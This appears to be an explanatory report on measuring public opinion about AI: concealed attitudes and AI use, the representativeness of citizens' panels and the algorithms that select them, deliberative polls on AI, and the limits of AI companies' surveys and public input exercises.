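Pollsters could repeat the comparison cheaply by asking half of a sample whether a use of AI is acceptable, and the other half whether they personally find it acceptable, whatever most people think. With 500 people in each half, the test could detect a difference of more than about 6 points. A list experiment with the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

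One study in progress combines guesses with a list experiment. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) registered a plan to ask 200 Australian university students about their own attitudes to AI and their guesses about other students, with bonuses for the most accurate guesses. They would ask a second sample of 300 whether secretly using AI for their studies is morally acceptable, some directly and others through a list. The registry entry contains no results. If 150 people saw each version of the list and their answers varied as much as in the example above, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the study could detect only widespread concealment.

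The Australian question is about a moral opinion, but one that students have an unusual reason to hide from their university. In both published results, people seem to think that others dislike AI more than they do, and to shift towards the view they attribute to others. These results are too few and too narrow for a pollster to use them to adjust any figure, but they make it unsafe to assume that the hidden opinion on AI is always fear of it.

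### Hidden use of AI

There is more evidence that people hide their use of AI than that they hide their views on it, and someone can hide one without hiding the other. For example, an employee may hide their chatbot use from a manager who disapproves, while telling everyone that AI needs stricter rules.

The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models. In that survey, 46% said they would hide their use, although 54% said other people should disclose theirs. ITPro reported a separate survey of the technology industry, in which 61% of employees and 73% of executives said their company considered it "lazy" to use generative AI for one's own work. Both surveys used direct questions, so they would miss people who also hid their use from the pollster.

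Indirect questions produce higher estimates of cheating with AI among students. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment, an indirect method, with Vietnamese undergraduates. According to *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, 9.6% admitted to cheating with AI when asked directly, while the list experiment put the share at 23.7%. The two methods gave nearly the same result, about 22%, when students were asked whether they intended to cheat. Students may therefore hide one thing about AI while answering frankly about another that seems just as embarrassing.

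*Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The Hechinger Report notes that the 30-point gap could mean that students underreport their own use, overestimate everyone else's, or both. Asking about peers cannot separate these explanations, so it is a poor substitute for a list experiment.

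Hidden AI use can still distort an opinion poll indirectly. Weighting by AI use, as suggested in an earlier section, depends on people reporting their use honestly. If some daily users claim never to use AI, their favourable opinions are counted with those of non-users, the group given the most weight.

### Staff at AI companies

People who work at AI companies know things about the technology that the public does not, and some have strong reasons to keep quiet. Confidentiality agreements forbid them from revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Whatever their contracts say, employees also have to consider how speaking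 out could affect their chances of promotion and future jobs in a small industry.

The following month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

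Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is better evidence of fear than the letter's length or tone, but four people are too few to support conclusions about OpenAI's whole workforce.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The increase from 13 signatories to more than 1,100 does not measure growth in concern, because the letters made different requests and each new name lowers the risk for the next person. The number of signatures could therefore rise sharply with little or no change in opinion.

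A signature on a letter shows that someone was willing to put their name to it. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording, never seen the letter or been afraid. Suppose 1,100 of 10,000 eligible employees sign. If half of all supporters were willing to sign, 2,200 employees, or 22%, supported the letter. If only one supporter in five was willing, the figure is 55%. The number of signatures fits both cases equally well. It isn't even a firm minimum for support, since some people may sign to please colleagues in a team where nearly everyone else has.

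An anonymous survey run by an outside organisation could narrow this range, because employees would not have to trust their employer with their answers. It should include people who have recently left, since those who disagree most may have resigned. A list experiment would protect respondents more but be less precise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if 1,000 staff took part. Neither method would free anyone to disclose confidential facts, so if officials want the evidence behind an employee's opinion, the person who provides it will need legal protection.

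## Recruiting a citizens' panel on AI that resembles the public

A private survey can record what people think about AI today, but many of them have barely considered the subject. A mini-public gives a small group time to learn about it first. Its organisers invite people by lottery, as a pollster would for a probability sample, but ask for days of their time instead of minutes. Nearly everyone refuses, and the few who accept may be those already interested in AI.

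### From the invitation to the first meeting

Organisers usually post letters to thousands of randomly chosen households, though some call random telephone numbers. The people who accept form a pool of volunteers. A second lottery picks the panel from this pool, with quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Some of those chosen drop out before or during the meetings, and substitutes may replace them.

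Organisers who invite people from an electoral register may miss immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. If they write to households, they need a rule about who may reply. When only one person per household can take part, an adult who lives with three other adults has a quarter of the chance of being selected that an adult living alone has, and the household may send whoever is keenest on AI.

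Few people invited to join a citizens' panel agree to take part. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 mini-publics in an OECD database that have a usable rate. Nine in ten had rates below 11%. About half of the database's entries give no rate, and those that do may count different things. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

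A panel can stop being random when too few people accept the invitation. In the Belgian municipality of Grez-Doiceau, the organisers of a panel meant for 100 people called 115 random phone numbers. Only three of the people they selected this way turned up, according to *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017). The other 44 members came through friends, family or advertisements. An official told only that the organisers had used random selection would not know that 94% of the members were recruited in other ways.

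Dropouts can unbalance a panel that was representative at the start. Suppose 18 of 60 members (30%) are interested in AI, the same share as in the population. If one of them and 12 of the others leave, the interested share rises to 36% (17 of 47). A substitute should therefore match the person who left on interest in AI as well as on age and sex.

### Why a balanced panel can still be unrepresentative

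Suppose 30% of adults are interested in AI and accept an invitation at a rate of 6%, while the rest accept at 2%. From 10,000 invitations, 180 interested people and 140 others join the pool. The overall acceptance rate of 3.2% is ordinary, but interested people make up 56% of the pool. If interest is equally common at every age, interested people are also 56% of the volunteers in each age group. Even if the organisers fill every age quota exactly, they should expect 56% of the panel to be interested in AI.

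Overrepresenting people interested in AI in the recruitment pool affects the panel's opinions if their views differ from everyone else's. For example, if 60% of interested people and 40% of everyone else want stricter AI rules, and interested people make up 30% of the public but 55% of the pool, then 46% of the public wants stricter rules, compared with 51% of the pool.

Chance adds a larger error on a typical panel. The median mini-public in the OECD database has 40 members, and Spada and Peixoto calculate that a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Running several panels would reduce that error, just as polling more people does, but neither would reduce the lean towards stricter rules.

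Quotas also usually apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of young people and the right number of people without a degree, but no young people without a degree. With five groups each for age, income, education and region, and two for gender, there are 1,250 combinations, and a panel of 40 leaves nearly all of them empty.

### What the selection algorithm equalises

When few people from a group volunteer, organisers must give those who do a higher chance of selection than other volunteers to meet the group's quota. Older software filled the seats one by one, trying only to avoid breaking a quota later, which left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that meets the quotas while making the chances as equal as possible.

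For example, suppose 110 people volunteer for a panel of 20, which must be half graduates and half under 50. The pool contains 60 older graduates, 20 younger graduates, 20 older non-graduates and 10 younger non-graduates. Ten younger graduates and ten older non-graduates would meet both quotas, but would exclude the older graduates, who are more than half of the pool. For each older graduate they include, the organisers must also include a younger non-graduate. Of the lotteries that meet the quotas, the fairest is the one that gives the least likely volunteer the best chance. It picks an average of 7.5 older graduates, 7.5 younger non-graduates and 2.5 from each of the other two groups. Younger non-graduates then have a 75% chance of selection and everyone else has 12.5%.

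Real panels have more quotas and far too many possible line-ups to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery among them, meaning the one that makes the lowest person's chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then adds the panel that would most improve fairness and works out the lottery again, repeating this until no addition helps. A random draw using the final lottery decides which of the listed panels will meet.

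Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older software on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was 2.6% with LEXIMIN and at most 0.03% with the older software. In nine of the ten panels, the older software gave at least one volunteer a chance close to zero. These volunteers tended to have several traits that were already common in the pool.

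LEXIMIN equalises chances only among volunteers. In the AI example, interested people are three times as likely as others to enter the pool, so they would be three times as likely to reach the panel even if every volunteer had the same chance in the second lottery. The algorithm also cannot choose people who threw the letter away. If the ten younger non-graduates volunteered because they love AI, each still has a 75% chance of selection, and the seats for younger non-graduates will go to enthusiasts.

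### How far members can differ from the public

A panel on climate change, not AI, shows how large the difference in attitudes can be. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, compared the members of Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly with the country's population:

| Trait or opinion | Members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourgish nationality only | 53% | 53% |
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
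| Upper secondary education at most | 36% | 46% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |

The assembly matched the country exactly on nationality, but its members differed most from the public on the subject they had come to discuss. Among them, 77% considered protecting the environment more important than jobs and economic opportunities. In the population survey, 51% put the economy first, so at most 49% can have put the environment first, at least 28 points fewer than in the assembly.

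An online quota survey supplied the figures for the population's attitudes. Such a survey has its own errors, and a difference of a few points means little in a group of 60, but a 28-point gap is too large to explain in these ways. On AI, however, the bias could go in either direction, because worried people might volunteer to demand limits and enthusiasts might volunteer to learn more. An organiser can check for bias by asking every volunteer a few questions from a recent probability poll, with the same wording, before sending any briefing material.

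The composition of a panel can also affect whether the public trusts it. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced the gain. When Paulis and colleagues told people in Luxembourg about the real membership of a citizens' assembly, it made little difference overall, although people who had liked the idea of the assembly became less willing to accept its proposals when they learned of an imbalance.

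### Why people refuse

Jacquet interviewed 34 people about why they had refused to join one of three Belgian panels. The most common reasons were that they preferred to spend the time on family or work, had another engagement, or doubted that the panel would have any influence. Less often, people felt unqualified, disliked speaking in groups, or saw the panel as a trick by politicians. One construction worker said he would have given his opinion on a new roundabout, but not on the social security system.

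Not every reason for declining an invitation biases the panel. A wedding on the same weekend probably has nothing to do with a person's view of AI, but distrust of politicians might be related to it, since someone who expects officials to ignore the panel may also doubt that they can control AI companies.

When a panel's subject is technical, people are especially likely to decline because they feel unqualified. As an earlier section reported, women, older people and people with less education more often answer "don't know" to questions about AI. If they also turn down panel invitations, a poll and a panel could agree because both are missing their opinions.

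Jacquet's interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours, so people who refuse every request for their time are probably missing from this evidence too. With only 34 interviews, the study can show what the reasons are but not how common each is in the population.

### Whether other channels do better

Defenders of mini-publics reply that parliaments, consultations and town meetings are even less like the public. Spada and Peixoto accept that a typical panel is more diverse than a traditional consultation, which tends to attract educated people with spare time and an interest in politics. But they note that panels also spend much more on recruitment. They know of only one study that compared random invitations with an open call for two similar events, and it found little difference in how inclusive the events were.

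The advantage over parliaments seems to depend on the quotas. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not use them, and its members, like elected officials, more often held white-collar jobs and had more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*.

Some practitioners rely on a high voting threshold instead. In *How representative is it really?*, Kyle Redman told Spada and Peixoto that the panels he works on need 80% support to adopt a proposal. Even if 80% overstated public support by nearly 30 points, most of the public would still agree. This reasoning would work for a poll, but panel members also persuade each other. If the people with the best argument against a proposal never volunteered, 80% of the panel may support it only because nobody made that argument.

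Lotteries have a clearer advantage against organised campaigns. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, the White House let the public submit questions online and vote on them. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, which observers attributed to a campaign by a group that supported legalisation. If a lottery sends 13,000 invitations in a country of 50 million adults, a group with 10,000 members will receive about three. The same 10,000 people could have almost doubled the number of responses to the British copyright consultation.

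### When AI helps to run the panel

Organisers can use AI to summarise what members say, check facts or translate, but this may put some people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 members of an online panel in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12. The researchers randomly described three of the tasks as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part.

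Interest averaged 3.95 points and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a modest drop of about 15% of the ratings' standard deviation. The drop grew by 0.13 for each additional point on a scale of perceived AI risks and shrank by 0.07 for each additional point on a scale of perceived benefits. For someone two points above average on risks and two below on benefits, the drop would be 0.70. Someone with the opposite views would slightly prefer the AI version, by 0.10.

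This would be a bigger problem for a panel on AI than for one on most other subjects, because it would discourage the people who see the most risk in the technology from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the imbalance did not follow familiar divisions such as education, so the usual quotas would not correct it.

The study measured stated interest in taking part, not attendance. Respondents also saw AI and human versions one after another, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a single invitation letter. People who have experienced AI assistance may also like it more than those who have only read about it. For a panel on AI, the safest course is still to use human facilitators and say so in the invitation. Fact-checking could be an exception, since respondents reacted similarly whether AI or people did it.

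### Getting a wider range of people to accept

Covering expenses does not seem to be enough. The three Belgian panels paid for travel, food and hotels and arranged childcare, yet only about 3% of the people they contacted agreed to take part. Some young parents told Jacquet they wanted to spend the weekend with their children, a problem that childcare does not solve.

None of the three panels paid its members. Many practitioners expect payment to raise acceptance rates, but Spada and Peixoto say that nobody knows by how much, or whether larger payments would introduce new biases. An organiser could find out by randomly varying the sum offered in the invitation letters, then comparing acceptance rates and the volunteers' opinions of AI, since a higher rate is of little use if the additional volunteers think like the first ones.

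Evidence is mixed on whether more people will accept invitations as panels become a regular part of government, as some practitioners hope. Two assemblies in Ireland, which has used them repeatedly, had acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5%, while assemblies in Georgia and Bologna, which had almost no previous experience with them, reached 44% and 17.5%. Making service compulsory doesn't ensure a representative panel either, since American juries still often overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

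Door-to-door recruitment in randomly chosen areas can reach people who are missing from official lists. A recruiter may also be better than a letter at reassuring people who feel unqualified to discuss AI, but organisers should test this before paying for door-to-door recruitment.

Balancing the panel on attitudes to AI addresses the problem more directly. In the earlier example, a panel of 40 would need 12 people who are interested in AI, from the 180 in the pool, and 28 who are not, from the 140 in the pool. The target for each group should come from a probability poll that used the same question, and the targets should include people who answered "not sure".

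This method has two weaknesses. Uninterested people who volunteer may differ from the 98% of uninterested people who refused, and volunteers can lie about their interest. In the example, an enthusiast could raise their chance of selection from 7% to 20% by claiming not to care. Organisers can make this harder by asking about AI among several other subjects and not announcing which answers affect selection.

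Organisers can also leave AI out of the invitation, as pollsters can, though the evidence that this helps is only indirect. They could describe the subject as "an issue facing the country", ask volunteers for their views on several issues, and reveal the topic before anyone commits to the meetings. Comparing those who then withdraw with those who stay would show how much the topic itself skews the panel.

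An organiser can also recruit people whom other channels have missed, instead of trying to mirror the whole public. After a planning process in Vancouver failed to attract renters, the organisers of a 2014 citizens' assembly there made a particular effort to include them. A panel on AI could similarly reserve seats for people who never use it.

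## Running a citizens' panel on AI and reading its conclusions

Balanced recruitment determines who attends the first meeting of a panel on AI. The panel's conclusions also depend on what members hear, who speaks and how the organisers record the result.

### What a panel measures

A citizens' panel measures what its members think after learning about an issue and discussing it, whereas a poll measures current opinion. At best, the panel's result estimates what the public would think if everyone went through the same process, though almost nobody will. Supporters argue that informed opinion is a better guide for policy, but it may not match what voters want today.

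A panel's conclusions can differ greatly from the views of the wider public. In 2007 a citizens' assembly in Ontario voted 94 to 8 for a new electoral system, but only 37% of voters backed it in the referendum that followed.

Suppose 46% of the public wants stricter AI rules. Before their briefing, 51% of a panel's members want them, and after the meetings 65% do. Of the 19-point gap between the panel and the public, 5 points were there from the start. The other 14 could come from the meetings, or from news that changed everyone's mind in the same weeks. A control group of similar people, who answer both surveys but don't attend, can separate the two. If support in the control group rose from 51% to 54%:

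effect of meetings = (panel after − panel before) − (control after − control before) = (65 − 51) − (54 − 51) = 11 points

Those 11 points still combine the effects of information and discussion. *California Considers*, a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab project on the state's future rather than AI, had two control groups, only one of which received the video briefing. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the video alone.

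An average can also hide how many people changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discussion that changes who agrees with whom from discussion that moves everyone in parallel. If a panel of 40 gains a net six supporters, six members may have switched in favour and none against, or eight in favour and two against. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, six switches would all go the same way about 3% of the time, and ten would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The number who switched in each direction is therefore worth publishing.

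### How members fall silent

In the best-known experiment on speaking time, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 small groups discuss how to redistribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or had to be unanimous. In most groups, women spoke for less than 75% as long as men. At 75%, in an hour's discussion between four men and one woman, each man would speak for 12.6 minutes and the woman for 9.5.

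The gap in speaking time between women and men disappeared in groups with many women that decided by majority, and in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously. When a decision must be unanimous, members have a reason to listen to a lone dissenter, but also to press that person to give in. A rule that equalises speaking time could therefore increase the pressure to agree.

People may give their opinions more freely in writing than face to face. Ho and McLeod (2008), in *Social-Psychological Influences on Opinion Expression in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, told 352 American students that they would discuss same-sex marriage with people who disagreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 100, students expecting to meet face to face rated their likelihood of giving their own opinion at 65.2, and those expecting an online chat room rated it at 72.6. The chat room mainly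 helped students who feared isolation. It did not significantly help those who were nervous about speaking in groups, although nervousness was the strongest predictor of silence. No discussion took place, so the study measured only what students expected to do. Many online panels meet by video, which offers less anonymity than a chat room.

Evidence on education is less direct. People with less education, who more often answer "don't know" in surveys on AI, may also defer to a graduate at their table or to the invited expert. Deference is hard to distinguish from learning, because both move panel members towards the expert's position. Few members can check a technical claim about AI for themselves.

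Dissent can also disappear when organisers write up the result. At a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, members settled some disagreements over their proposals by vote. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the wording they approved but no vote counts, so a reader cannot tell whether a proposal passed by 39 to 1 or by 21 to 19.

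### Protecting dissent, step by step

1. Before the briefing, ask members to answer the main questions by secret ballot, and ask a control group the same questions.
2. Seat members at tables of five to eight and change the groups between sessions, so that one confident speaker does not influence the same people throughout. Avoid placing one or two women at a table that decides by majority.
3. Give each table a trained facilitator with no stake in the outcome. The facilitator can have everyone write down a view before anyone speaks, call on quiet members first and keep track of speaking time.
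4. Repeat the secret ballot at the end, separately for each proposal, with a "not sure" option. If 34 of 40 members raise their hands for a proposal but only 27 support it in secret, at least seven voted differently in public.
5. Invite members who opposed a proposal to write a minority report in their own words, and publish it beside the main one.
6. Publish the questions, the count from every ballot and the number who switched each way.

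Software can do some of the facilitator's work. The video platform used in Stanford's forums manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants and intervenes if someone is uncivil. At a forum on AI glasses, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). But 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, so a human facilitator may still be needed.

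No published experiment appears to have compared these measures on a panel about AI. The two secret ballots are probably the most useful, since they can reveal pressure that the other measures failed to prevent.

### What panels on AI have concluded

Stanford's lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, some with Meta. A deliberative poll is a large mini-public whose members answer the same survey before and after their discussions. The table lists four of these polls and the Swiss assembly.

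| Panel | Subject | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | How chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 |
| Meta and Stanford, 2024 | AI agents | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| Stanford, 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| Meta and Stanford, 2025 | AI glasses | 319 in the US | Yes |
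| Swiss assembly, 2025 | AI in general | 40 | None |

For Meta's 2023 Community Forum, YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels, and roughly 9% of them took part. Of the American participants, 60% had already used a chatbot. Over two years later, Pew found that only 49% of US adults used chatbots, although the questions differed. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless calls the results generalisable to each country's population.

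Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. In the United States, the change in their ratings differed significantly from the control group's on only four proposals, compared with seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. With about 36 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results per country. The largest American change was a 0.6-point shift against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Most American opinions therefore changed little, or too little for a sample of this size to detect. Chang and colleagues consider the unchanged opinions informative too, because people kept them after hearing the opposing arguments.

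The people who completed the forum are not fully comparable with the control group. Only 41% of the Americans invited to the forum completed it, while the control group could include people who would never have turned up. If people willing to give up a weekend were also quicker to change their minds, the comparison would overstate the effect the forum would have on everyone.

The 2025 forum on AI glasses produced bigger changes:

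| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses capture only what the user directs | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Glasses decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| No rules on use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |

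Part of the change came from people who had given no opinion before the forum. Among those with an opinion, support for user control rose 6 points, from 81% to 87%, about half of the 13-point rise in the table. A control group answered both surveys, but the published results compare the groups only before the forum, so outside events could explain some of the change.

Participants became more willing to give opinions, but their technical knowledge improved unevenly. The share who could identify a description of "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. People can judge whether they want to be filmed without knowing how a model is trained. On more technical questions, however, a fall in "don't know" answers may overstate what a panel has learned.

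In all ten country samples across the three Meta forums, more people saw AI as a positive influence on their lives after deliberating than before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. These increases did not predict later public opinion. In the United States, the positive share rose from 50% to 54% in 2023, but in a new American sample in 2025 it was only 38% before deliberation and 47% after.

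The Swiss assembly was smaller but gave its members more control over the agenda. Organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered. The 40 members chose five issues over four days and drafted proposals on each. Their priorities differed from those of the survey respondents. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for AI policy, and 36% of all answers were for data protection, compared with 9% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly devoted one of its five issues to work, including a proposal to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, while data protection shared an issue with ethics and cybercrime. Discussion may have made jobs seem more important to members, or they may have wanted five distinct subjects.

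Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, which is sometimes useful alongside these panels, describes an online survey of 1,400 adults in spring 2025 and two online focus groups. It is not a mini-public, because respondents read or heard arguments and then answered again, without several days of learning or discussion. Support for privacy protections rose from 81% to 86%, and for civil rights protections from 73% to 80%. Diffusion concludes that knowledge reinforces support for regulation. But three of the five messages that respondents rated in real time were the research team's own, so the increases may reflect persuasion more than knowledge.

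### Whether organisers steer the result

Meta sells AI glasses, and its 2025 forum asked how people should use them and who should make the rules. None of the proposals addressed whether companies should sell the glasses at all. Organisers can influence a panel most easily when they choose the proposals, because members rarely vote on a question that organisers leave out.

Defenders of the Stanford forums point out that an advisory committee vetted the briefing material and that experts with competing views answered participants' questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and 503 participants in the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the forum's materials for balance. Some results were also inconvenient for the sponsor. At the forum on glasses, opposition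 to devices that automatically decide what to capture rose from 55% to 73%, and only 24% wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public. These safeguards and results are good evidence against simple manipulation, but an outside committee that checks a briefing may not influence which subject the forum discusses.

Taking proposals from an existing bill or law gives organisers less freedom to choose what a panel considers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used provisions of Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. This method leaves out options that legislators never considered, but the sponsor does not write the proposals.

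The choice of speakers can matter as much as the briefing. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center, which organised and partly funded the event, gave expert presentations on the first two days. In one of the final proposals, members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the examples. They may have reached this view on their own, since 57% of respondents to the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they were better placed to judge whether a speaker seemed fair than to notice which arguments were missing.

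Members of the Swiss assembly also became more favourable to AI on average, as participants had at the Meta forums. TechEquity, the advocacy group that commissioned the Californian survey, argues for stronger government protection in its *California AI Compass* (2025), and opinion in that survey moved towards regulation. In each case opinion moved in a direction that suited the organiser. That could be a coincidence, and people can like AI more while wanting stricter rules. Many forum participants also tried chatbots for the first time around the event, with the share of American participants who had used one rising from 60% to 71% in 2023. Familiarity alone might have improved their opinion.

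Organisers could test their own influence by randomly giving half the participants a briefing written by critics of AI companies and the other half one written by the companies, before everyone hears both sides. If the halves still differ at the end, the briefing affected the result. With 160 people in each half, the test could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove a sponsor's commercial interest, but someone would still have to choose the speakers and combine the proposals. At the European Commission's citizens' panels, the organising team merged the small groups' ideas into the final set that members voted on. Letting members approve the merged wording, as the Swiss assembly did, gives organisers less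 room to change the meaning.

### What governments have done with the results

No published account appears to trace a change in AI law to any of these panels. The Swiss proposals include a new federal office for AI, but the EPFL AI Center presents them as a basis for further debate and mentions no government commitment to respond to them.

In 2026, California's government combined an open consultation on AI and work with small live discussion groups. Anyone could answer the questionnaire between 7 May and 2 July. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the state planned to choose the groups' members by lottery from participants who had expressed interest. The governor's office said the groups would reflect the state's workforce, although everyone in them had volunteered. Government Technology reports that a language model helps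 categorise and summarise the comments, which gives the state another reason to publish the originals.

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports more than 2,700 participants. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy. The announcement also lists existing measures such as SB 53, a law on advanced AI that cannot be a response to the exercise because it took effect in January 2026, before the exercise opened in May.

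An organiser can make a panel's influence easier to trace by asking the government, before the first meeting, to promise a written answer to each proposal by a fixed date.

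## Judging what AI companies learn from their own users and panels

An AI company can survey its own users for much less than a deliberative forum costs. Their answers may show whether the product works, but they are a poor guide to public opinion because they leave out people who avoid AI.

### Who a company hears from

Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in early 2026, so any survey of chatbot users leaves out about half the adult population. Many users also ignore requests for their opinion, and some never get one. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviews users with an automated tool that it offers to people with personal accounts but not to those on workplace plans. An office worker whose employer introduced Claude against her wishes would therefore get no invitation through her work account.

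Companies also pay people to choose the better of two answers, and train their models partly on those choices. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) says that outside platforms recruit and manage these workers. Someone who objects to AI seems unlikely to take the job, and a rater choosing between two answers cannot say that the chatbot should not have answered at all. Anthropic also trained its Claude 4 models on user data, but only from users who had opted in, which probably leaves out the people most worried about privacy.

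AI companies also hear opinions from their own employees. These employees chose to work in AI, and some keep their criticism to themselves, as an earlier section described. Employees also decide what the company asks its users and panels.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match on race because the company's tools did not track it (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

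They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. According to Anthropic's blog post of the same title, participants had to say they had discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But a filter that admitted all of those people would still exclude 42% of adults, and this one was stricter.

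Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. They removed duplicates and nonsense, along with proposals outside the exercise's scope, such as keeping AI from people with criminal records. Software then divided participants into two groups according to how they voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The lowest score in the constitution was about 0.723, equivalent to agreement from roughly 85% of each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). A rule with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and fail. This scoring method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but the finished constitution therefore shows little about where people disagree.

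About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, but in March 2024 it reported adding only one principle from the exercise to Claude's own list, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. When Anthropic later announced a longer document to replace that list, it mentioned feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public exercise.

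### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. About 23,000 were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa. The main article does not report how many people received the invitation, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

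Claude also classified the transcripts and rated 67% of interviewees as positive about AI overall. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found AI valuable, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Some interviewees may also have been more polite about AI because an AI was asking. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence that said 67% of "people" viewed AI positively so that it referred only to interviewees.

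The interviews are more useful for finding problems with the product. The most common concern was unreliability, which 27% raised, and 12% complained that AI was too restricted. Anthropic says the results inform how it builds Claude and led to a further study of users' wellbeing, but it names no specific change to the model.

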